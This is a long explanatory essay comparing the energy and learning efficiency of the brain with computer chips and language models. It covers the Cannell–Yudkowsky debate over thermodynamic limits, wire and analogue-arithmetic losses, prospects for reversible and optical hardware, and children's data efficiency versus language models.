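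Wolpert also expects neurons to be far from the limit, though he says he doesn't know. A paper he had recently co-written found that ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, use only about 100 times the minimum energy, so biology can get fairly close to the limit for some tasks. The argument that neurons are further from the limit depends mostly on their need for large, reliable signals. If every practical device needs such signals, as Cannell argues, the energy isn't wasted.

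### Computer chips on the same scale

Ma and Guo write that modern computers use a billion times more energy than their Landauer limit. Their own data give a much smaller gap if each chip operation erases 128 bits, the number used for the brain. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card performs 82.5 trillion operations a second on 450 watts, or 5.5 picojoules per operation, which is 14 million times the limit. El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer on the November 2024 ranking, uses 11 picojoules per operation, or 28 million times the limit. The gap exceeds a billion if each operation erases only one bit, but the same assumption would lower the brain's efficiency from 79% to 0.6%.

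Tye and colleagues count gates, which puts the RTX 4090 closer to the limit. It uses about 11 picojoules to multiply two 32-bit numbers and add the result to a total, which is 3.6 million times the minimum for a thousand gates. Wolpert estimates that silicon computers in general use about 10 million to 100 million times the minimum energy.

Chips designed for AI save energy by using less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a multiplication and an addition together take about 1.4 picojoules. Dividing the brain's 20 watts among its synaptic signals gives 0.02 to 2 picojoules each. If one multiplication and addition is equivalent to one synaptic signal, the chip uses 0.7 to 70 times as much energy as the brain for the same work. This comparison understates the chip's energy use because it assumes top speed, which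 the chip reaches only when data arrive fast enough.

Chips, like the cortex, use much more energy to move information than to calculate with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 20 femtojoules to add two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, which is roughly 64,000 times as much. Even if a batch of 300 users shared each fetch, the fetch would use about 200 times as much energy per user as the addition.

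## Whether reliability, wiring and analogue arithmetic raise the minimum

A synapse uses about 3.5 million times the Landauer limit (kT ln 2, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit) for each signal it receives. Yudkowsky takes gaps of this size as evidence that a machine could think with far less energy than a brain. Cannell replies that the Landauer limit is the wrong comparison, because a working computer has to switch reliably, send signals along wires and do arithmetic, and each of these takes far more energy than that minimum.

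Yudkowsky's figure comes from *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an essay mainly about why estimates of the brain's computing power make poor forecasts of AI. He wrote that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows, because it pumps thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of axon and dendrite to prepare for the next spike. By contrast, he noted, ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, may be close to 100% efficient, but it is more than 1.5 billion years old. He gave no calculation for the brain figure, but it would be right if a synaptic signal did the work of about seven bit erasures.

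*Brain Efficiency* puts the brain within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a computer of its size, and within a few orders of magnitude of the limit if the computer could be smaller, with shorter wires. One electronvolt (eV), the unit of energy used in the argument, is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The Landauer limit at room temperature is 0.018 eV.

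### The energy of a reliable switch

Heat keeps every particle in a computer moving, and occasionally it knocks a bit into the wrong state. If the wrong state lies an energy E above the right one, the chance of finding the bit there is roughly

p = exp(−E/kT)

At room temperature, where kT is 0.026 eV, switching a bit with 0.02 eV gives an error nearly half the time, which makes the bit useless. The error rate falls to 2% at 0.1 eV and to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ at 1 eV. Cannell therefore takes 1 eV, or 55 times the Landauer limit, as the realistic minimum for fast, reliable switching.

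A large chip may need slightly more energy per switch. If ten billion transistors run at 1 GHz and half of them switch in each cycle, the formula predicts about 80 errors a second at 1 eV. Cannell gives a rate of two errors a month for a chip at about this energy, but the formula gives that rate only at 1.5 eV. Either way, such a chip would need only about one watt, while the GPUs of 2021 used a hundred or more. Cannell concludes that those GPUs were at most two orders of magnitude above their limit, and probably only one once the wires are included.

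He then estimates the brain's efficiency by comparing it with the GPU. By his count, the two perform a similar number of operations a second, but the brain uses a thirtieth of the power. Taken literally, this puts the brain's power use between a third of the limit and three times the limit. Since nothing can run below a true limit, this one must apply only to the GPU's particular circuits, and a different design might do the same job with less power.

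*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply by a writer who uses the name DaemonicSigil, accepts that a reliable bit needs a large energy difference. It denies that the computer must lose that energy at each erasure. Suppose an operator removes the barrier between states 0 and 1, so that the particle can hop between them, and then slowly raises the energy of state 1. The higher that state gets, the less often the particle is in it, and raising an empty state takes no work. The average work to raise it to E is

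W = ∫ dx/(1 + e^(x/kT)), taken from 0 to E, = kT ln 2 − kT ln(1 + e^(−E/kT))

At 1 eV the last term is negligible. The chance of an error is only 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the average work is still only 0.018 eV. The operator can then restore the barrier and lower the empty state without doing any work. The physicists who confirmed the Landauer limit in 2012 used a similar arrangement. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) reports that they trapped a tiny bead in a double well made by a laser and tracked it as it flipped from one well to the other.

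Cannell raised two objections in the comments on DaemonicSigil's later post, *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*. The first was that an average over many erasures does not apply to erasing one particular bit reliably. But the energy varies from one run to the next, while the erasure succeeds practically every time. The second was that the machinery for raising and lowering the states consists of particles that something must hold in place, so the 1 eV requirement reappears there. DaemonicSigil answered that the machinery makes the same movements in every cycle, whatever the bit's value was, and so creates no new information to erase.

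DaemonicSigil seems to be right about the physics, and Cannell about present chips. Mike Frank, a specialist in reversible computing whose work both sides had cited, said in the discussion that his figure of about 1 eV applied to conventional designs, which throw away the energy of each signal. He agreed that better procedures could get closer to kT ln 2. But they generally take longer, and most analyses leave out the energy needed to run the controls, which can be substantial. The extra time is a smaller obstacle for a machine as slow as a brain, which has a millisecond for each step, a million times longer than a chip running at 1 GHz.

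### The energy of a wire

The largest energy losses in Cannell's analysis come from wires. He models a wire as a row of tiles one nanometre long, roughly the quantum wavelength of a 1 eV electron. Each tile copies the bit from its neighbour and loses about 1 eV. Moving a bit one millimetre therefore takes about 100 femtojoules, or about 10 if the wire works at 0.1 eV and relies on error correction. Real wires on chips use tens to hundreds of femtojoules per bit over the same distance, which Cannell treats as support for his model.

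For the brain, he assumes around a million kilometres of axons and dendrites, or 10¹⁸ nanometres, carrying 10 bits a second:

10¹⁸ nm × 10 bits/s × 10⁻¹⁹ J per bit per nm = 1 W

Levy and Calvert estimated that long-distance communication in the cortex uses 3.5 watts, so on this model the brain's wiring is within a factor of ten of the minimum. The result depends on the data rate. If the average neuron fires once a second and conveys about three bits per spike, the minimum falls to 0.3 watts, and Levy and Calvert's estimate is about twelve times that.

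DaemonicSigil's basic objection is that thermodynamics sets no minimum for moving a bit, because moving it erases nothing. This leaves the match with real chips to explain, and Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, explains it without tiles. Steven Byrnes, who trained as a physicist, points out that a wire and the metal around it store charge, as a capacitor does. Changing the wire's voltage wastes an energy CV², where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. A random bit differs from the one before it half the time, so the average loss per bit is

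½CV²

Byrnes assumes a voltage of 0.5 volts and a capacitance of about 89 femtofarads per millimetre. He chose a capacitance lower than present chips achieve to allow for future improvements. These values give a loss of 11 femtojoules per millimetre, close to the lower end of Cannell's range. At about 150 femtofarads per millimetre, the lowest capacitance Intel had achieved, the loss would be 19 femtojoules per millimetre, also within that range. But in Byrnes's formula the loss is proportional to the square of the voltage, and a wire can work at less than 0.5 volts.

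A transistor blocks current by raising an energy barrier in front of each electron. The barrier has to be about 20 kT high to stop electrons from leaking over it, which takes roughly 500 millivolts. A signal in a wire involves many electrons at once, so its voltage only has to stand out from the noise in the wire. Byrnes estimates that 0.7 millivolts would be twenty times the noise. Engineers use 500 millivolts for both transistors and wires because it is easy, so the wires lose (500/0.7)², or about 510,000, times more energy than they need to. This is almost exactly Yudkowsky's number, but the match is a coincidence, since his number concerned ions in neurons.

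Byrnes also rejects the picture of a bit hopping along a wire from tile to tile. A signal crosses a 100-micrometre wire in about a picosecond, while the voltage at the far end takes perhaps 100 picoseconds to rise, so the voltage rises along the whole wire together. One stretch never holds the new bit while the next still holds the old one, so there is nothing to overwrite.

*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) reproduces a calculation by a participant called spxtr, who tested Cannell's bound on a real product, a rigid coaxial cable. A one-watt signal at 5 GHz loses more than 0.9 watts as heat over 100 metres of the cable. If the only noise is thermal, the remaining signal could in theory carry about 160 billion bits a second. Dividing the heat by the bit rate and the distance gives less than 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which is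 under a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure.

Cannell replied to Byrnes that he regretted calling the wire limit "fundamental" and had meant a trade-off between energy, space and speed. Much larger carriers of information, such as the waves in a coaxial cable, can easily use less than 1 eV per nanometre, but billions of coaxial cables won't fit on a chip or in a skull. Carbon nanotubes might cut energy use a thousandfold but would be slower than copper. He still found it significant that evolution and engineering had produced wires of similar efficiency from entirely different materials. By his figures, the thinnest axons use about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, while axons with myelin use about 5 × 10⁻²¹, which is similar to copper.

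The tile model describes an axon better than a metal wire, because an axon renews its signal along the way. But an axon with myelin does so about once a millimetre, rather than once a nanometre. If each renewal needed 1 eV, the minimum would be a million times lower than Cannell's. Merkle estimated that one jump takes 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, or 31,000 eV, which is 4.5 orders of magnitude above 1 eV and 6.2 above the Landauer limit. Wolpert likewise told Open Philanthropy that a neuron uses very complicated physical machinery to send a single bit along an axon.

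Wires still use a lot of energy in practice, and the brain's layout saves much of it. Cannell calculates the power needed to run a brain-sized network on a GPU that keeps its 10¹⁵ bits of weights in memory three centimetres away. Reading all the weights once would use 3 kilojoules, so reading them a hundred times a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain stores its weights in the synapses, where it uses them, and sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, of which there are about 10,000 times fewer. An engineer could copy this layout without copying anything else about neurons.

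### The energy of a multiplication

In a typical artificial neural network, each connection multiplies an incoming number by a stored weight. Cannell assumes that a synapse does something equivalent in analogue form, using the size of a current to represent a number, with a precision of about 8 bits.

Precise analogue arithmetic takes more energy because the charge carriers in a current arrive at random. If N arrive on average, the number varies by about √N, so the current can represent only about √N distinguishable levels. Eight-bit precision requires 256 levels, and therefore 256², or about 65,000, carriers. Cannell rounds this to 100,000. At 0.1 eV each, 65,000 carriers need about 6,600 eV, or about 10⁻¹⁵ joules. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second, the whole brain would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

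One signal arriving at a real synapse uses about 10 femtojoules, or 62,000 eV, roughly ten times this minimum. Cannell adds that about as many ions cross the receiving membrane as his estimate requires. This match is the best evidence for his view, because it explains why the synapse uses so many ions. If it must distinguish 256 levels with a noisy current, most of the ions that seem redundant are useful.

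However, the answer depends heavily on the number of bits, since each extra bit quadruples the number of carriers. Cannell cites measurements of about 5 bits for synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. He prefers 8 partly because artificial networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well, and partly because the largest synapses, which are the most precise, use most of the energy.

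DaemonicSigil objects that a computer doesn't have to multiply in analogue form. A reversible digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers without losing any energy. If it then erased both inputs, it would lose at most the energy needed to erase 16 bits, or 0.32 eV. The brain may need the randomness of its analogue signals, but that doesn't raise the minimum, because a computer can gain energy by taking in random bits from its warm surroundings.

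| Assumed minimum for one synaptic signal | Energy (eV) | What a synapse uses, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit analogue multiplication | 6,600 | 10 |
| 5-bit analogue multiplication | 100 | 610 |
| 8-bit digital multiplication, erasing only the inputs | 0.32 | 195,000 |
| Erasing one bit | 0.018 | 3.5 million |

This table covers most of the dispute. Yudkowsky's gap of 500,000 is 50,000 times Cannell's gap of 10. The choice between an analogue multiplication and an ideal digital one accounts for a factor of 20,000 in that difference.

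The ideal digital circuit is also much further from anything an engineer can build. Tye and colleagues count about a thousand gates for a 32-bit multiplication and addition. If each gate lost 1 eV, the total would be about 1,000 eV, before any wiring. An 8-bit circuit needs fewer gates. Cannell expects conventional digital multipliers to overtake analogue ones at about 8 bits, so below that precision a synapse may be a sensible design for a machine that can't recover its energy.

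### Cheap operations and wasteful thinking

If Cannell is right about how much energy reliability, wiring and analogue arithmetic require, the brain performs its physical operations energy-efficiently, but it might still perform far more of them than its thinking requires.

A comment on the prize announcement explains the difficulty by comparing synapses with chips. If a chip can do a million multiplications a second, anyone can give it a million pairs of numbers and get back their products, but nobody can use a million synapses that way. A count of synaptic operations describes activity inside the brain and can't be converted into an amount of finished work. In his report, Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough to reproduce what the brain does, and warned that the most efficient way to do the same tasks might look nothing like a brain.

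Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of adding 16,986 and 11,398. A person who takes ten seconds to do this runs a 20-watt brain for 200 joules. The adding circuit in a chip needs about 20 femtojoules, 10¹⁶ times less. The comparison is unfair, because the brain is also controlling breathing and posture and processing vision, and because arithmetic is one of the things brains do worst. But the gap comes from using billions of noisy parts for a job that suits a few hundred exact ones, and it is too large for any improvement to the synapses to close.

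Yudkowsky makes the same point about speed. Someone who had to build a spreadsheet program on 100 Hz hardware might need a billion processors to make it usable, but that wouldn't show that spreadsheets inherently need that many. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one by doing its tasks in turn, but the reverse often fails. He infers that a skilled designer with fast parts could build general intelligence that uses fewer total operations than the brain. He presents this as obvious, though the spreadsheet example shows only that it holds for some tasks. Face recognition divides well among slow parts, and nobody knows how much of general intelligence does too.

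In the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the brain's wiring and learning rules are probably efficient because natural selection worked on them over the same period in which it made the hardware efficient. This argument is weaker than his argument from physics, because selection has had far less time to refine the abilities that distinguish humans from other animals than to refine ion channels.

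### The concession and the prize

In the comments on DaemonicSigil's reply, Cannell wrote that his limit had always applied only to conventional, irreversible computers, and that reversible machines could obviously do better eventually. *Brain Efficiency* mentions such machines but sets them aside as impractical. Another commenter objected that Cannell often left this qualification out, and that "near the thermodynamic limit" sounds like a proof that nobody will ever do better. Cannell agreed that this was fair and that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

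Cannell did not agree that this vindicated Yudkowsky. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023), he argues that Yudkowsky must have meant conventional computers too, because Yudkowsky blamed the inefficiency on pumping ions and compared the brain with an enzyme. Neither would be relevant to a comparison with superconducting or optical machines. This is a reasonable guess at what Yudkowsky had in mind, but his sentence refers to the thermodynamic limit without qualification. Read literally, it is about right for a synapse. Cannell instead estimated how much better an engineer could do with the kinds of parts now in use.

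Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who organised the prize, announced the result in July 2023. Cannell and Eli Tyre had added money to the original $250, and Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil received $150 each. Erdil, who later wrote the Epoch AI paper on the speed of language models, won for pressing both sides to state exactly where they disagreed. He had also been the first to suggest working out the losses in a cable.

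The prizes rewarded new technical arguments, regardless of who was right, and Gietelink Oldenziel judged them as a self-described layman. His change of mind is still informative. He had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, and when he opened the contest he found DaemonicSigil's first reply unconvincing because it relied on exotic machines. After more than a hundred comments, he thought the tile model "seems likely invalid" and wanted the claims explained in more detail and peer reviewed. He still found Cannell's account of the trade-offs between energy, speed and memory sensible and important.

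### Reversible, superconducting and optical hardware

The importance of Cannell's qualification depends on whether anyone can build the machines it leaves out. The chips that run AI systems in 2026, including the unusual designs from Cerebras and Taalas, all discard energy at every step.

Reversible computing has the most to offer, because it could avoid most erasures. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* traces the idea to Charles Bennett, who in 1973 began studying how to make more of an algorithm's steps reversible, and describes decades of later work on how much extra time and memory this takes. Practical hardware has lagged far behind. Cannell described the field in 2023 as more or less one researcher, Frank, and some graduate students. He expects reversible machines to be large and very sensitive to noise. Small errors accumulate in a reversible computer until it spends energy correcting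 them, whereas an ordinary computer cleans them up whenever it erases. Frank is more hopeful, but he too says these designs need a lot more work before anyone can call them practical. In 2025 Vaire Computing, a start-up that Frank had joined, reported that a test chip had recovered part of the energy its circuits used.

Superconducting wires have no electrical resistance, but they have to be cold. DaemonicSigil points out that some superconductors work in liquid nitrogen, at 77 kelvin, which is cheap to make. Cooling by itself doesn't reduce the minimum energy of an erasure. A bit erased at temperature T releases only kT ln 2, but a perfect refrigerator needs (T₀ − T)/T joules of work to move each joule of that heat to a room at temperature T₀. Adding the two gives

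kT ln 2 × (1 + (T₀ − T)/T) = kT₀ ln 2

which is what the erasure would have cost in the warm room. Any saving must therefore come from the wires and switches, and it has to outweigh the cost of removing whatever heat they still produce. That takes at least 2.9 joules of work per joule of heat in liquid nitrogen, and about 74 at the 4 kelvin of liquid helium, which many superconducting circuits require.

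Light already carries data over long distances with little loss, and in March 2025 Nvidia announced network switches with optical parts in the same package as the chip. Light is harder to use inside a chip because a photon with an energy of 1 eV has a wavelength about a thousand times that of an electron with the same energy. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's reply cited a Berkeley thesis with a plan for optical links that use one femtojoule per bit from end to end. At Cannell's figures for wires, these links would use less energy than wires over distances above 6 to 60 micrometres. Cannell guessed that replacing every wire longer than 100 micrometres would remove about half the wiring on a chip and perhaps halve the chip's energy use. Byrnes knows of no plan for replacing more than 90% of the wiring.

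Byrnes puts more weight on switches that could work at a few millivolts, which would cut losses in ordinary wires. One candidate is a microscopic mechanical switch that closes by physical contact. If its moving part carries a hundred electrons' worth of charge, it needs only a hundredth of a transistor's voltage to overcome thermal noise. Another is a tiny converter in front of each transistor that raises the voltage 500-fold, so the wires could run at one millivolt and lose 250,000 times less energy. A group at IBM worked on a version made from materials that change shape under a voltage, but appears to have abandoned it. The US National Science Foundation spent $50 million over ten years on a centre at Berkeley for such low-energy electronics. Byrnes thinks several of the approaches are physically sound, but he isn't counting on any of them reaching commercial chips.

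Even perfect wires would not cut a brain-like machine's energy use by a factor of a million. Cannell estimates that wiring accounts for about 90% of that energy, so eliminating its losses entirely would save a factor of ten. A million-fold saving would reduce the brain's 10 watts to 10 microwatts, which at 10¹⁵ operations a second leaves 0.06 eV per operation. A machine could multiply 8-bit numbers with that little energy only if it also avoided most bit erasures, which would require reversible logic throughout.

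## How well the brain uses its hardware

Better switches and wires would reduce the energy each operation uses, but even a brain made of efficient cells could waste energy if its circuits took unnecessary steps or it learned badly.

### Recognising an object in tens of steps

People can recognise what is in a complex picture in 100 milliseconds to a second. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell allows about 10 milliseconds for each step, enough for a group of neurons to collect a few spikes and pass on a result, so recognition takes between ten and a hundred steps in a row. Cannell considers this close to the fewest possible. He infers that no machine made of conventional parts could think much faster than an artificial brain running on the same parts at the same clock rate. That would limit the speed gained from a better design, but not from faster parts.

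Experiments suggest that the simplest recognition takes only about ten steps. *The power of the feed-forward sweep* (VanRullen, 2008) describes one in which 16 people looked at photographs and responded to animals in some rounds and to vehicles in others, so the same animal photograph was sometimes a target and sometimes not. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity began to differ between the two cases about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared, so by then the brain had registered what the picture contained as well as its colours and shapes. VanRullen counts up to ten synaptic stages between the retina and the areas that recognise objects, which leaves 10 to 20 milliseconds for each, long enough for most neurons to fire only once.

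In another experiment, people had to respond to P but not to R or B. On some trials, P appeared for 26 milliseconds before one of the other letters replaced it. People consciously saw only the second letter, yet their earliest responses, over a span of about 25 milliseconds, were the same as if P had appeared alone. VanRullen concludes that these responses came from signals that travelled straight through the visual system, and that awareness requires about another 100 milliseconds of feedback. *Searching for memories, Sudoku, implicit check-bits* describes a similar time limit for recognising a familiar face, which allows feedback within each visual area but not between areas.

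Each eye sends about a million fibres to the brain, and a neuron in the neocortex has about 7,000 synapses, so it takes at least two layers of neurons before one cell can depend on every fibre. Ten stages is five times that minimum. Nobody knows how many of the extra stages are necessary, because the minimum doesn't account for what the cells have to compute.

The quick path also does not handle every picture. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) reports that people who saw a picture for 100 milliseconds performed 92% as well as they did with two seconds. The extra time matters more when the object is hard to recognise. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues showed 24 people objects turned to odd angles and asked them to choose between two names. With unlimited time, people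 were right 98.9% of the time and took an average of two seconds, or 200 of Cannell's steps, including the key press. When the picture disappeared after 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy fell towards that of specialised image-recognition networks, the best of which scored 70.1%.

*Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) argues that loops in the visual cortex let it interpret images fundamentally better than a single pass could. If so, the ten-step path produces a fast first guess, and its step count is weak evidence of how efficient the slower process that solves the hard cases is.

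### Why vision may be a special case

Cannell argues that the brain's efficiency at vision shows that it is efficient in general, because the visual areas are ordinary cortex that would learn to process sound if they received it instead. But a general-purpose learner can still be much better at some tasks than others. Vision suits slow components because separate cells can process every patch of an image at once.

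Even within vision, the quick path works best for familiar things. VanRullen reports that people can sort photographs of animals at the edge of their view while a difficult task occupies their attention. Under the same conditions, they are much worse at distinguishing a disc that is red on the left and green on the right from its mirror image. The disc is a far simpler picture, but it belongs to an unfamiliar category that an experimenter invented.

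The brain is inefficient at arithmetic by Cannell's own measure. If a person takes ten seconds to add two five-digit numbers, as in Yudkowsky's example, the addition uses about 1,000 steps of 10 milliseconds. The school method has five columns, each of which depends on the carry from the one before, so the brain spends about 200 steps on each column. Cannell accepts this kind of example in a footnote, where he limits his claim to tasks that mattered during evolution and calls the case for inefficiency "quite strong" for multiplying large numbers.

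Natural selection has had little time to adapt the brain to reading, formal logic or written mathematics. Writing is about 5,000 years old, or 200 generations, and for most of that time few people could read. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes how readers reuse parts of the cortex that evolved for vision. Formal logic and written mathematics are even more recent. *The nature of properly human mathematics* (2022) describes mathematicians' thinking as slow, prone to error and limited to about seven objects in working memory. With so little working memory, people have to write down intermediate results that a computer would store.

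Planning is much older than writing, but people also do it one step at a time. According to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. A player who could explore several lines of play at once would have a great advantage, and the brain seems to have enough neurons for it. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with 650,000 artificial neurons, which Zheng and Meister compare to a few square millimetres of cortex. The prefrontal cortex, which helps to plan and control behaviour, has as many neurons as 5,000 fruit flies. Artificial neurons are much simpler than real ones, so these comparisons are rough, but they make it unlikely that people consider one move at a time because they have too few neurons.

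### Learning from a hundred million words

Language models learn from far more words than any person hears or reads. Xie and Alanwar estimate that a person takes in 30 million to 400 million words by age 20. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses a figure of 350 million for a person of college age. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) puts a 13-year-old's total at about 100 million and compares it with the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. The table counts each token as three quarters of a word.

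| Learner | Words | Multiple of a 13-year-old's total |
|---|---|---|
| 13-year-old | about 100 million | 1 |
| 20-year-old | 30 million to 400 million | 0.3 to 4 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | about 11 trillion | 110,000 |
| Qwen3 (2025) | about 27 trillion | 270,000 |

A person reading without a break at a typical speed of 238 words a minute would need about 90,000 years to read Llama 3's training text.

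These ratios exaggerate the brain's advantage, because the models also learn far more than a child does. Their training text covers many languages, programming, medicine and law. A fairer comparison trains a model on about as many words as a child encounters and tests it on something every child learns, such as grammar. A typical test measures which of two sentences the model gives the higher probability, where the sentences differ in one respect, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that a small model trained in the ordinary way on about 300 billion tokens gave the correct sentence the higher probability 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

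Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM challenge have competed to train better language models on less text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 10 million and 100 million words for this year's two main contests. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews winning entries and related studies and finds that the models generally did not match people on grammar.

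The contest favours the models in some ways. They can go through the text ten times, so a model given 100 million words can read a billion, and *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules do not limit computation. The models also only have to choose between two sentences, which is easier than judging one by itself, something people can do. But the models in the main contests get only text, while a child can see what a speaker is pointing at. Making the text more like what a child hears has not reliably helped. Bazin and colleagues report that the 2025 winner of the 10-million-word contest used no speech addressed to children, and that arranging text from simple to complex did not consistently improve results.

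### Why children get faster at learning

Children also seem to improve at learning in a way that models do not. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used parents' repeated reports on the words that 1,841 children could say between the ages of 8 and 36 months. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word depend on age t as

odds ∝ tᵏ

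When k is 1, each word the child hears counts as much as the one before, and a larger k gives later experience more weight. Frank's estimates of k for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Suppose a one-year-old has a one-in-a-thousand chance of saying a particular word. With k at 10.6, the odds at age two are about 1,550 times higher, which raises the chance to 61%. With k at 1, the chance at age two would be 0.2%.

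Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The models' k was about 1. He suggests that children differ from the models because their memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and because they use the words and grammar they already know to work out new words. His evidence is statistical, and some of the acceleration may come from children getting better at producing words they already understood.

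Frank's results fit the view that the brain has a better way of learning, but an inborn timetable could also explain part of them, because genes influence how a child's brain matures. The genome cannot contain much detailed knowledge. Zheng and Meister calculate that it holds at most 0.8 gigabytes, even if every letter shaped the brain, whereas the weights of Kimi K2.6 fill about 500 gigabytes. Genes could still specify an effective learning rule or make babies attend to faces and voices, since neither would need much space.

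Children may also need fewer words because they get more information from other sources. Xie and Alanwar cite a calculation by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, fifty times the text in the largest training sets. They also cite a lower estimate of 10⁷ bits a second from each eye, which comes to about eight times the text if the child's eyes are open for 12 hours a day. However, much of what a child sees hardly changes from one second to the next.

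People born blind provide a test of this explanation, because they learn language without visual input. Xie and Alanwar report that blind people even learn from language what animals look like, and largely agree with sighted people about their shape, texture and size, though less about their colour. So sight cannot be the main reason that people need so few words. But blind children still have touch, sound and people who answer them, all of which a model trained on text lacks.

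How much developers could gain depends on why children need fewer words than language models do. If it is because children's input is richer, developers could give models more video and conversation. If the brain has a better learning rule, finding it could greatly improve models without any more text. If the advantage comes from evolution, a model's huge training set may partly replace what genes give a child, so needing that much data would be weak evidence that the model learns badly.

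### Cannell's estimates four years later

In 2022, Cannell judged that AI had roughly matched the brain's efficiency at learning to see, but not at learning language. He estimated that an older person has taken in 10 billion words, which assumes five words a second, day and night, for 64 years. Even at the rate implied by Xie and Alanwar's highest figure, the total at 64 would be about 1.3 billion. Cannell also converted his figure of 400 billion tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, into 100 billion words, although the usual conversion gives 300 billion. With both corrections, GPT-3's training text was at least 230 times a person's lifetime total, rather than the ten times his figures imply, so the brain's advantage in language was much larger than he thought.

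Cannell expected that models would need slightly more than 10¹⁴ parameters, and a similar amount of data, to roughly match people on language benchmarks. By 2026, models had passed typical human scores on many such tests with far fewer parameters. Kimi K2.6 has 10¹², about a hundredth of his figure. He had suggested that models use their parameters about as efficiently as the brain uses its synapses, but on benchmarks they now appear to do better. The comparison favors the models, because a brain must also control a body and store a lifetime of memories.

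His estimate for Go contains a mistake. He writes that AlphaZero reached the level of a human champion after about 4 million positions, or 40,000 games, the same number of games he estimates for a professional's first ten years. But he describes the training as 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, which is 400 million positions, or 4 million games. By that count, AlphaZero needed a hundred times as many games as the professional.

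Correcting these figures strengthens Cannell's view that brains learn efficiently from limited data. It also shows that data efficiency can conflict with the other measures. The brain needs less experience than AlphaZero to learn Go, but it takes years to get that experience, while AlphaZero takes hours or days.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister measured something different, the rate at which people turn information into behaviour. Their main example is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. They count five characters to a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist's rate is

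2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Random letters would each carry more information, but typists copy them much more slowly. The calculation leaves out how hard the typist strikes each key, because that does not affect the text.

Slow fingers do not seem to explain the low rate. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one champion inspected a cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, which gives 65/5.5, or 11.8 bits a second. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for many other activities.

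| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

Ten bits a second is therefore a round figure for rates that vary tenfold. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated an even lower rate, 3 to 4 bits a second, for the control processes that select what a person attends to.

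The senses take in far more information than behaviour expresses. Zheng and Meister estimate that each of the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit 270 bits a second, for a total of 1.6 billion. They put the ratio of sensory input to behavioural output at about 100 million. Much of that input is redundant, and the retina compresses it before sending it on. Sengupta and colleagues estimate the retina's useful output at 20 megabits a second, which lowers the ratio to about 2 million.

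By the same measure, a language model that writes 750 tokens a second produces about 2,800 bits a second, 280 times as much as the typist. But output in bits, like words per second, is a poor measure of thought. The brain uses 20 watts, or two joules for each bit typed, but most of that energy goes to other work, including seeing the page and controlling the hands.

Critics have mainly objected that the figure leaves out this other work. In The New York Times (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei said that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He accepted the low figure for conscious tasks, calling the argument for it "pretty airtight". Xie and Alanwar describe a published comment in which Sauerbrei and a colleague, J. Andrew Pruszynski, argue that controlling movement occupies most of the neurons in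 the central nervous system.

Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, tries to put a number on movement. If 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions, and someone records them ten times a second, describing a person's posture takes

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits/s

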